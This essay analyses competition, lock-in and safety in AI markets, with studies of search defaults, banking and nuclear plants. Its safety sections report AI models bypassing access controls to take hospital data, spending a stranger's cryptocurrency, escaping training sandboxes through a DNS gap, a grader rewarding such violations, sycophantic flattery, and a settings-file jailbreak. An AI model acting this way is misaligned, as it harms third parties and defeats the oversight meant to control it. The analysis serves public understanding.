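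Users can take some of their data with them when they switch assistants. OpenAI and Google let them download their ChatGPT and Gemini conversations. In October 2025, Anthropic introduced a way to import memories into Claude. A ChatGPT user, for example, pastes a prepared request into ChatGPT, which writes out what it has stored about her, and then pastes the answer into Claude. She doesn't need any help from OpenAI to do this.

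The imported list contains only what the old assistant included, and the user may not notice what is missing. Anthropic called the feature experimental at launch and warned that Claude might not absorb everything or keep personal details unrelated to work. A downloaded archive is more complete but harder to use, because another assistant has to pick out the useful facts from perhaps a thousand conversations. Neither method transfers permissions for other apps, and the user has to rebuild any custom assistants or scheduled tasks.

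EU data-protection law gives people a right to move personal data they have provided to one company to another. European regulators interpret this right as excluding what the first company has inferred from that data. If ChatGPT inferred that a user likes short answers, the right may not cover that, even though a new assistant needs this kind of information.

An exported memory also goes out of date. Gemini can keep learning about someone from Gmail and Google Calendar, so a rival needs continuing access to those services more than it needs a copy of past chats.

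### Paying Google users to try Bing

People may stay with a product even when switching takes almost no effort. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,354 people who used search engines on desktop computers. At the start, 96 percent mostly used Google. The researchers recorded participants' searches with a browser extension and randomly assigned each person to a control group or one of three groups that got different offers.

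| What the researchers did | How Google users responded |
|---|---|
| Asked them to choose a default search engine and helped them set it | 1.2 percent chose Bing |
| Offered most of them $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again | With $10, 58 percent switched, and 33 percent of those kept Bing |
| Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone | 81 percent accepted, and Bing still had 46 percent of the market among them two months later |

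Hardly any Google users chose Bing when asked to choose, so most evidently thought they preferred Google. But a third of those who switched to Bing for two weeks decided to keep it. In a later survey, 66 percent of those who kept it said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57 percent said they had got used to it. Many had apparently underestimated Bing because they had never used it much.

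The group with the two-day offer shows the effect of inertia. Among those who kept using Bing, 38 percent said they preferred it, while 42 percent said they had forgotten or been too lazy to switch back. Multiplying 81 percent by 46 percent suggests that Bing's market share in the whole group was about 37 percent two months after the two-day payment.

Allcott and colleagues built an economic model from these results. In the model, a user switches only if she is paying attention and thinks the other search engine is better by enough to justify the effort of switching. They estimated that this effort was negligible but that 34 percent of users were persistently inattentive. They then used the model to predict the effects of different remedies.

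| Remedy | Bing's gain in market share | Effect on consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| A choice screen when people first install Chrome | 1.3 percentage points | Small gain |
| Bing as the default on every browser | 39 points | Loss of $73 per person a year |
| Bing as the default at first, followed later by a choice screen | 15 points | Almost none |
| No switching costs, inattention or mistaken beliefs | 13 points, from 11 to 24 percent | Gain of $6 per person a year |

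Even without any of these obstacles, Google would keep about three-quarters of the market. Most of its share therefore seems to come from people preferring it, though defaults and mistaken beliefs add a good deal.

The researchers also made Bing worse for some participants by reversing the order of its search results. Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, though the true effect could be anywhere from zero to about 9 points. This weakens the argument that a company will keep its products safe to protect its reputation, because if people barely react to visibly worse search results, they may not react to slightly worse safeguards either.

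The experiment covered only desktop computers, and the participants were richer and better educated than American adults generally. Microsoft, which owns Bing, provided data. Three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft's research division, and another had consulted for Google.

### How far this applies to AI assistants

People probably have more mistaken beliefs about assistants than about search engines, because assistants improve so quickly. Someone who tried Gemini in early 2025 and disliked it knows very little about Gemini now. Inattention should matter too. If holding down a button on the phone opens Gemini, some people will use it because they never change the setting.

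But ChatGPT succeeded even though OpenAI has no phone operating system, which suggests that many people look for an assistant that isn't already on their phone. They can also use two assistants side by side, so a new company has a chance to win them over gradually.

The finding that switching costs are negligible in search probably doesn't apply to AI assistants. Most people would miss very little of what Google Search has stored about them, whereas an assistant's memory becomes more useful over time. This could make the delayed choice screen, which did well in the search model, less effective for assistants. After a month with the default assistant, people would know more about its quality, but they would also have taught it their habits. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring the choice screen to offer to transfer the memory to the new assistant.

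Regulators increasingly rely on choice screens, but there is little evidence on whether these can change markets, even in search, where regulators have used them for years (Kandula, 2026, *Competition by Design*).

### Paying to make Gemini the default

Google has long paid other companies to make its search engine the default, including $20 billion to Apple in 2022. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search through such agreements. His final judgment on remedies, issued in December 2025, also covered Gemini because he didn't want Google to use the same methods in AI.

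Google may still pay Samsung to make Gemini the default assistant, but the contract can't last more than a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025). Google also can't require Samsung to install Gemini as a condition of being paid for placement of Google's search engine. It can't stop Samsung from offering a rival assistant on the same phone either, according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*. Judge Mehta refused Google's request for looser rules for its AI products, according to May's *US judge enters final judgment in DOJ search monopolization suit against Google* (2025).

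The government had wanted to ban payments for defaults altogether. The Justice Department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) explains why Mehta decided against it. He accepted that a ban could stimulate competition, but worried that it would harm phone makers and browser developers that depend on the money. He also thought AI companies were in a better financial position to compete with Google than older search engines were. He said he would reconsider a ban if competition didn't recover.

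A one-year contract gives OpenAI a chance to outbid Google every year, but it doesn't enable OpenAI to pay as much. Suppose being the default is worth $10 per user each year to Google, which can earn money from advertising, and $4 to a rival. Google can win every year by paying slightly more than $4. The one-year limit helps if the rival's product improves so much that being the default is worth more than $10 to it, which is more likely in AI than it was in search.

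The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks Google is repeating its search strategy with Gemini. The group's *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) says Google has paid Samsung "enormous sums" to make Gemini the default on Galaxy phones. It also points to Apple's deal to pay Google $1 billion for the Gemini technology behind Siri. Google pays Apple far more than that for search, so the group suspects Google is in effect subsidising Apple's use of Gemini.

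The Samsung payments are good evidence that Google is willing to buy defaults for Gemini. The Siri deal is weaker evidence, because Apple is paying for technology it sells under its own name. Gemini's share of the chatbot market has grown quickly, but Gemini has also improved a lot, so we can't tell from the growth alone how much the defaults contributed.

Both sides have appealed. Google argues that Apple and the browser developer Mozilla chose its search engine because it gave their users the best experience and earned them the most advertising revenue, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The search experiment partly supports Google, since most people prefer its search engine, but it also supports the government's case, because a default keeps people from finding out whether they would like something else.

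The Justice Department is asking the appeals court to ban Google from paying to be the default, though it has dropped its demand that Google sell Chrome. State governments also want a ban, arguing that Google could otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that Google and the Justice Department jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. The appeals court had not ruled by 5 December, so Google can still pay for Gemini to be the default.

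Mehta also ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, including AI companies, and to supply them with search results for five years. Allcott and colleagues estimate that Google's data would raise the share of Bing's results that people click only from 23.5 to 24.8 percent, though they call this part of their work speculative. Mehta thought additional searches were more valuable than that, and found that they had helped Bing become nearly as good as Google on Windows computers. For an AI company, the search results may be more useful than the data, because an assistant needs current web pages to answer questions about today's news and building an index of the web is expensive.

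### What a business has to move

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that a business changing its AI supplier may have to transfer data, working methods, security procedures and staff skills.

Suppose a company has built a customer-service agent on GPT and wants to use Claude instead. Its programmers can redirect the requests in a day or so. But they wrote the agent's instructions by trial and error with GPT, and Claude may follow them differently, so they will have to adjust the instructions and run hundreds of test conversations. If the tests give higher scores to answers that resemble GPT's, for example in their layout, the programmers will have to change the tests too.

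The change is worthwhile if

monthly saving × months of use > one-off cost of switching

If the company spends $20,000 a month on GPT, switching to Claude at a 30 percent lower price would save it $6,000 a month. If the switch requires $30,000 of new instructions and tests, the company would recover that money in five months. The investment is reasonable if Claude stays cheaper, but poor if OpenAI matches the price in two months. The company might do better to design the agent for several models from the start, so that each later switch costs less.

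Surveys from 2025 suggest that many businesses use several models but don't often switch suppliers. Menlo Ventures found that 11 percent of the teams it surveyed had switched suppliers in the previous year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. Another investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, surveyed 100 technology executives and found that 37 percent were using five or more models. Both firms invest in AI companies, and much has changed since the surveys.

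Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share of business spending on models fell from about half in 2023 to 27 percent at the end of 2025. Suppliers' shares can change that fast even if few customers leave, because the market is growing and companies can give new projects to a different supplier. New projects help newcomers such as Anthropic grow, but they don't make it easier for a company to move an old project.

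Changing cloud provider is usually much harder. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that less than 1 percent of cloud customers switched each year. Some who stayed were presumably satisfied, but others may have relied on databases and security tools that only their provider offers. Discounts can also discourage switching. A company that has promised to spend $10 million with Amazon over three years in return for a discount gains little by moving to Google after one year if it still has to pay the rest.

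EU law now requires cloud providers to let customers leave with no more than two months' notice, and bans charges for switching from 12 January 2027. The ban removes the fee for taking data out, but the company still has to rewrite its software. If moving the customer-service agent to another cloud as well as another model costs $600,000 instead of $30,000, the company will need more than eight years to recover that cost from the saving of $6,000 a month.

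### Cheaper models and more developers

Falling prices and new entrants in the model market are the best evidence against strong lock-in. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the price of using language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, while the number of organisations developing them rose from 9 to 47.

The OECD also counts the developers that offer the best performance available at some price, because more developers wouldn't help customers much if most of the models were poor or overpriced. The number of developers meeting this standard has risen from two to eight in three years, and a model usually remains the best at its price for only a few months. This strongly suggests that newcomers can enter. If one supplier raised its prices sharply, a business starting a new project would have several good alternatives.

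The prices are per unit of text sent to or received from a model, so a customer's total bill may still rise. If the price falls by 80 percent but an AI agent uses ten times as much text as a chatbot did for the same job, the job costs twice as much.

Falling prices are also compatible with lock-in. Economists have long recognised that companies may compete fiercely for new customers and then overcharge them once they are stuck. If a supplier expects to make $100 from a customer who can't easily leave later, it can afford to lose up to $100 attracting that customer now. The OECD's price index shows that customers are getting good deals now, but it can't rule out that some suppliers expect to recover their losses later.

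### Changing the model but keeping the platform

Easy switching between models may make a platform more attractive. A company that uses Microsoft's Copilot can choose another developer's model without moving its documents and passwords off Microsoft's systems or retraining its staff. Model developers then have to compete for a place in Copilot, while Microsoft has less reason to worry about losing the customer.

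Marciniak makes the related point that several models may be available but all depend on the same cloud or the same route to users. A new developer can enter by making a good model and getting it onto existing platforms. Replacing Microsoft's whole platform is much harder, because the newcomer would also have to offer email, document storage and security controls that a large company trusts. So the 47 developers are good evidence of competition between models, but poor evidence that a business can easily leave Microsoft.

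Fear of cyberattacks could widen this gap. The OECD expects that as AI agents become more connected to companies' computer systems, security worries could make switching more expensive and push customers towards buying AI and security together from one large supplier. For example, a security team that has spent six months checking what Copilot can access will be reluctant to repeat that work for Claude.

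### How to measure whether lock-in is growing

Several measurements would be more useful than market shares for finding out whether customers are stuck.

| Measurement | What would suggest growing lock-in |
|---|---|
| Share of customers who leave after a price rise or a clear improvement by a rival | Fewer leave after changes of similar size |
| Suppliers that businesses choose for new projects, compared with those they keep for old ones | Old projects increasingly stay with suppliers that the same businesses no longer choose |
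| Prices for existing customers at renewal, compared with offers to new ones | Existing customers pay a growing premium |
| Share of people's requests that go to a second assistant | People keep two accounts but use only one |
| Payment that people demand to change assistant for a month | The amount rises with how long they have used the old one |

The last measurement would require an experiment like the one on search, in which some participants got help moving their memory and connected apps. If that help greatly reduced the payment they demanded, better portability tools would be worth requiring. If it made little difference, regulators should pay more attention to defaults and to people's mistaken beliefs about the alternatives.

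When Anthropic suddenly withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, it accidentally tested whether business customers could switch suppliers, including customers who would never have volunteered for an experiment. Anthropic and its competitors could publish how much work moved to other suppliers, how long that took, and how much came back when the model returned.

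## Whether large integrated firms have deployed AI more safely

If most customers stay when a product gets worse, the fear of losing them won't do much to make its owner careful. Lawsuits, regulators or the principles of its staff may still make the owner careful, so we have to look at what the firms have done.

The claim that large integrated firms are safer combines several claims. A firm can be large without owning many layers of the AI stack, like OpenAI, or own many layers and still face strong rivals, like Alibaba. It can also spend heavily on safety and still do a lot of harm. A fair test would check separately whether size, ownership of layers and number of rivals are each associated with more spending on safety and less harm per use.

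Safety spending is hard to compare because developers don't report it in a common form. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power used by the company's new monitoring at roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use. This weakens the argument that safety work is a fixed cost and large firms can therefore afford more of it, because a developer that runs ten times as many agents pays about ten times as much to monitor them.

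### Why raw incident counts mislead

The number of incidents the public hears about depends on three things:

reported incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms found and published

Suppose one company's AI is used a billion times and causes one harm per million uses, and the company finds and publishes half of these harms. A smaller company's AI is used 100 million times and causes three harms per million uses, but the company finds and publishes only a fifth of them. The public hears of 500 incidents at the first company and 60 at the second, although the second company's product causes three times as many harms per use.

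Counting incidents also gives the same weight to an agent that wastes someone's afternoon as to one that breaks into a hospital's computer systems. The firms that look hardest for problems will tend to record the most.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

The broadest comparison of developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best, and could weight the indicators as they liked. The Institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the six areas, using the American scale where an A is worth 4 points and an F 0.

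| Company | Large consumer platforms beyond AI | Overall grade | Current harms | Answered the Institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | C+ (2.66) | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | None | C (2.28) | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Search, Android, YouTube | C (2.01) | C | Yes |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | D+ (1.32) | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | None | D- (0.88) | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Shopping sites | D- (0.87) | C- | No |
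| xAI | X | F (0.65) | F | No |
| DeepSeek | None | F (0.47) | D- | No |
| Mistral | None | F (0.33) | F | No |

Integration doesn't explain the grades. The four companies that belong to a group with another large consumer platform average 1.21, and the other five average 1.32. Size doesn't explain the grades well either. Meta, whose apps have billions of users, scored half as much as Anthropic, but Mistral, a small company, came last.

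Nine companies are far too few to rule out a real difference. Even if they were a random sample, which they aren't, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap between the two groups would run from about 1.5 points in favour of the specialists to about 1.3 points in favour of the platform owners. The Index also leaves out Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, three of the firms for which the argument about integration matters most.

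The five companies that answered the Institute's survey are also the five with the highest grades. If answering had nothing to do with grades, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Perhaps careful companies are more willing to answer questions. But the Index also rewards disclosure directly, since information sharing is one of its six areas and one indicator gives credit for completing the survey. The Institute admits that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor safety, and that it can't verify what companies say about themselves.

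The grades for current harms are more relevant, but they don't measure harm per use. They combine benchmark scores with privacy, watermarking, military work and publicly reported incidents. OpenAI and Google both face lawsuits over deaths that families blame on chatbots. With a billion users each, they would probably face more such suits than a small developer even if their products were just as safe.

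### OpenAI's misbehaving agents

OpenAI has published more about its own failures than most developers, though not entirely by choice. In early September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not told the public about the episode and promised rules for disclosing such cases, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

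On 16 September, OpenAI released six reports along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. A month later, its disclosure page listed 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most had happened in May or June, so the list grew mainly because OpenAI was finding and publishing old cases. Using the list to measure safety would wrongly suggest that the company became much more dangerous in the autumn.

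In one of the cases that OpenAI rated critical, an internal model tried to get data from a government website. The site blocked its request, but the model bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. Its written reasoning included several questions about whether this was ethical. Another AI model graded the work and marked some of the resulting answers correct. In training, good grades make a model more likely to repeat what it did, so a grader that misses this kind of violation can reinforce it.

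In another case, on 26 June, a model found the details of someone else's cryptocurrency wallet online and used the wallet to pay for something it needed to finish a task. It reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered this in September.

In cases like these, OpenAI controlled the model, the software around it and the training environment, so it could install better safeguards without permission from a phone maker or an app store. That control also gave it the ability to catch these agents, but it failed to do so for months. Its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and didn't cover every training run in which a model could use tools.

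Anthropic's figures are a little easier to interpret because they include the total number of test runs. It reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three in which Claude models had escaped the test environment and reached real systems, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. That is about 2 per 100,000 runs, though with only three cases the underlying rate could plausibly be from 0.4 to 6 per 100,000. The two affected companies hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them.

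The reported cases do not show that Claude misbehaves less than OpenAI's models, because Anthropic searched one kind of test, in which an outside partner had set up the network isolation incorrectly, while OpenAI's cases come from many kinds of work. Meta has also reported that a model reached real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

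### Two pauses in training

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks. During the pause, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. New rules required staff to stop a run if they couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it was a false alarm.

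Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the first round of repairs was not enough. On 20 September, an agent in a training environment reached an outside public chatbot by exploiting a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numbers. According to OpenAI's timeline, given by 吴 (2026) in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, but they took two and a half hours to end the run. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed.

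OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again, until 1 October, but kept ChatGPT and its developer service running. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, it now trains these models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Control did help in this case. OpenAI noticed the September escape in minutes, after taking months to notice some of the June escapes, and it could stop its own training without negotiating with anyone. But a small developer that trains its own models can do that too. The benefit came from controlling the training systems, and also owning a phone or office software business would not have increased it.

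The pauses also indicate that a leading developer can slow down on its own for a few weeks despite competition, though it is unclear whether one would do so for a year. OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays", and it went ahead although its competitors hadn't agreed to stop. Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By late September, however, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training.

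### Grok in the app stores

Apple and Google had a chance to use their control over another company's AI in January 2026. Users of the social network X had been asking its built-in assistant, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

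Vertical integration made the abuse of Grok's image generator worse. The same company owned Grok and the social network, so anyone could request an image in a public reply and Grok would post the result there. A company that made only an image generator would have needed the network's permission to do that. The owner could also have shut the feature off everywhere at once, but at first it only restricted some image requests to paying users. In mid-January, after regulators in several countries had opened investigations, it announced a block on undressing real people in pictures.

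On 9 January, three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until the problem was fixed. Both companies have rules against such material but left the apps up. In April, NBC News reported on a letter in which Apple told senators that it had privately found both apps in breach of its rules and demanded changes. According to the letter, Apple later decided that X had largely fixed the problem but Grok had not, so it rejected an update to Grok and threatened to remove the app.

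Apple's control therefore helped somewhat, but Apple used it slowly and in secret. Parents who looked at the App Store in January could not have known that Apple thought Grok broke its rules. Google didn't remove the apps either, so its power to remove them had no visible effect.

Apple can act faster. In October 2025, it removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, on the day the US Justice Department asked it to. Removing Grok would have been riskier for Apple, because xAI was already suing it for allegedly favouring ChatGPT in the App Store. xAI could have cited a ban in court as another example, even if Apple had good reasons for it. An independent body with the power to order the removal would have spared Apple that problem.

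Reviewers for the Safety Index cited reports of Grok "being used to nudify people including minors", and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the index.

### When rivals shortened testing, and when they improved it

The best evidence that competition makes a large firm less careful comes from Google. By 2021, it had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it kept from the general public partly because it worried about safety and its reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a public chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks later. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that a senior Google manager had overruled members of her team who thought Bard wasn't ready. The main change in those months was that Google, still as large and integrated as before, had a serious rival.

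OpenAI has faced similar pressure. According to the Washington Post, the company fit safety tests of GPT-4o into one week in May 2024 to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that people testing the company's newest models had days for work that used to take months.

Written commitments have also weakened. According to the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all softened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this voluntary system began to erode before governments had built anything durable to replace it. Some of the new wording mentions rivals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable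 safeguards, provided it announces the change and judges that overall risk wouldn't rise much. The race model would lead one to expect such a clause, but a company that wanted an excuse to relax its requirements would write the same thing, so the wording alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue that the hope of dominating the market gives developers a reason to under-test their models and under-report risks. They would prefer software that sends each question to whichever of thousands of models suits it best, with independent "judge" models checking quality. Several of them work for Martian, which builds such software, and their paper offers more argument than data. But they make a useful point. If the winner can expect to take most of the market, companies will race hardest just before the market becomes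 concentrated. The eventual winner might then be careful, but only after all the companies had been reckless while competing.

Competing firms have also found safety problems in their rivals' products. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Each company had the skill to find the other's faults and a commercial reason to look for them, and a monopolist would have no such rival. Brave, which makes a competing browser, also found the flaw in Perplexity's Comet.

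Developers may also copy each other's good practices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists many features that rival companies' policies share, including conditions for halting development. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other outside groups would work inside the company. The announcement came less than three weeks after METR finished a similar stay at Anthropic. Either company might have done this without the other, since the public and governments were pressuring both.

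The Future of Life Institute wants its grades to encourage this kind of rivalry by getting companies to compete on their reputation for safety. Results so far are mixed. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, but OpenAI's grade fell. OpenAI doesn't seem to think rivalry and goodwill are enough. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to act jointly and for governments to adopt measures that "shift incentives".

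### What happened when banks faced more competition

Economists have studied how competition affects risk for much longer in banking than in AI. The main argument for limiting competition is that a bank with a profitable future has more to lose. Suppose a gamble would earn a bank an extra $10 million but carries a 1 percent chance of ruin. If the bank's future profits are worth $2 billion, the gamble has an expected cost of $20 million, so the bank will refuse it. If new competitors reduce those future profits to $500 million, the expected cost falls to $5 million and the gamble becomes attractive.

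Michael Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, found that among large American banks in the 1970s and 1980s, those with more market power held more capital and paid lower interest on uninsured borrowing, a sign that lenders thought them safer.

Banks with market power might have gained it by being well run, so a natural experiment is more convincing than a correlation between market power and safety. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022) studied one from nineteenth-century America in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*. Opening a national bank required $50,000 of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people but $100,000 in a slightly larger one. The higher requirement didn't apply to existing banks, so towns just above and just below the population cutoff had similar banks but different barriers to new ones. Where entry was easier,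 existing banks lent more, which helped the local economy, but they also took more risks and were more likely to fail.

Some evidence suggests that concentration makes banks riskier. Banks with market power can charge higher interest, and borrowers who pay more may take bigger risks to repay their loans. Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2006) compared about 2,500 American banks and another 2,700 in 134 countries, and found that banks in more concentrated markets were closer to failure. This is a correlation, so I put more weight on the evidence from nineteenth-century towns. But other studies suggest that the effect varies with a country's regulation.

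The main difference between bank failures and AI accidents is who bears the losses. A profitable bank is cautious because its owners would lose their future profits if it failed. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, most of the immediate damage fell on Hugging Face, and OpenAI kept its customers. Market power therefore makes an AI developer cautious only about accidents that would threaten its own future.

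### What happened when companies bought nuclear plants

Starting in the late 1990s, about half of America's nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity on the open market. Several buyers built up large fleets. Critics feared the new owners would spend less on safety.

In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman compared how safety changed at nuclear reactors that were sold with how it changed over the same years at those that stayed with regulated utilities. This removes the effect of anything that made all reactors safer at once. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, workers' exposure to radiation and serious enforcement actions by the regulator. Safety didn't deteriorate at the reactors that were sold, and by some measures it improved. Those plants also produced more electricity.

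A likely reason is that an owner who sells on the open market earns nothing from a reactor while it is shut down, and the faults that endanger people often shut it down too, so preventing them also protects profit. An AI firm could have a similar incentive to stop its agent from deleting customers' files. The incentive is weaker when an agent quietly breaks into somebody else's website to complete a task, because the customer still gets the result and the harm falls on someone else.

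Hausman's study provides very little evidence about disasters. A hundred reactors running for ten years give 1,000 reactor-years. If the chance of a major accident were 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be 90 percent. If the new owners had doubled that risk, it would still be 82 percent. A few years without a disaster at an AI company are equally weak evidence about catastrophic risk.

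The nuclear companies were also running old reactors, whose dangers engineers understood, rather than racing to build something new. Their regulator kept inspectors at every plant and could order a plant to close. AI developers keep training models with abilities nobody has seen before. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that this makes it hard to argue for a model's safety as rigorously as engineers do for a nuclear plant. Hausman's results are therefore encouraging about large profit-seeking owners with a strong inspector on site, which no AI developer yet has.

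## What happens when many services depend on the same models

The damage from a faulty AI model depends partly on how many services use it. Suppose ten services, including a bank's fraud checks and a hospital's appointment line, each have a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a day, whether the services use ten unrelated models or share one.

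If ten services use unrelated models and each fails independently on 1 percent of days, at least one fails on about 9.6 percent of days, nearly always alone. The chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If they share a model and fail only when it does, all ten fail together on 1 percent of days, a pattern called correlated failure.

Sharing a model makes failures rarer but larger. This increases the expected harm if ten simultaneous failures do more than ten times as much harm as one, which they often do. If one bank's payments stop, its customers can use another bank's card, but if ten banks' payments stop at once, many people can't buy food. Suppose each of ten services has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, one failure does one unit of harm, and harm grows with the square of the number of services that fail. The expected harm is then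 0.109 units a day with unrelated models that fail independently and 1 unit a day with a shared model that makes all ten fail together, about nine times as much.

### Outages, shared errors and security flaws

The simplest way for many services to fail together is an outage. In October 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud service disrupted numerous financial firms, according to *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. It also took down Perplexity's AI assistant. A shared model can become unavailable even when nothing is wrong with the computers, as Fable 5 did in June 2026. UK Finance, a trade body for banks, warns that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once.

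Errors can be harder to notice because the service keeps answering. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered users but also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

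OpenAI had changed how it scored the model's answers during training, partly by counting users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favor flattery, because people often like to hear that they are right. OpenAI thinks this change and others, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Testing it on more users would probably have given the same misleading result, since people enjoy flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

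Attackers can also exploit a weakness that many services share. In April 2025, the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated a type of prompt, written to look like a settings file, that got past the safeguards of models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several other developers. That August, criminals stole access tokens for Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their sales websites, and used them to copy data from those companies' customer databases. Google's security researchers said the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. The criminals got in by breaking into one shared supplier, not by tricking the chatbot's model.

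### Whether different companies' models make the same mistakes

Using models from several companies helps only if the models fail at different times or in different ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they make different mistakes. Two good models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the paper measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

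| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and compared some of the ratings with human ones. The models tended to overrate and underrate the same applicants.

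Choosing a different supplier made surprisingly little difference. On the Helm questions, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than similar models from different companies. Accuracy mattered much more. In the researchers' regression, when two models from different companies have average accuracy, their wrong answers match about 60 percent of the time. This rises to about 74 percent when each model's accuracy is one standard deviation above average. Kim and colleagues cite another 2025 study, by Goel and colleagues, that also found more capable models make more similar mistakes.

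The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates the problem. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would often choose the same one. Also, when a test's official answer is wrong, two accurate models that both answer correctly will appear to share an error. This could partly explain why more accurate models seem to share more errors, but it is less likely to explain why models with similar designs agree more.

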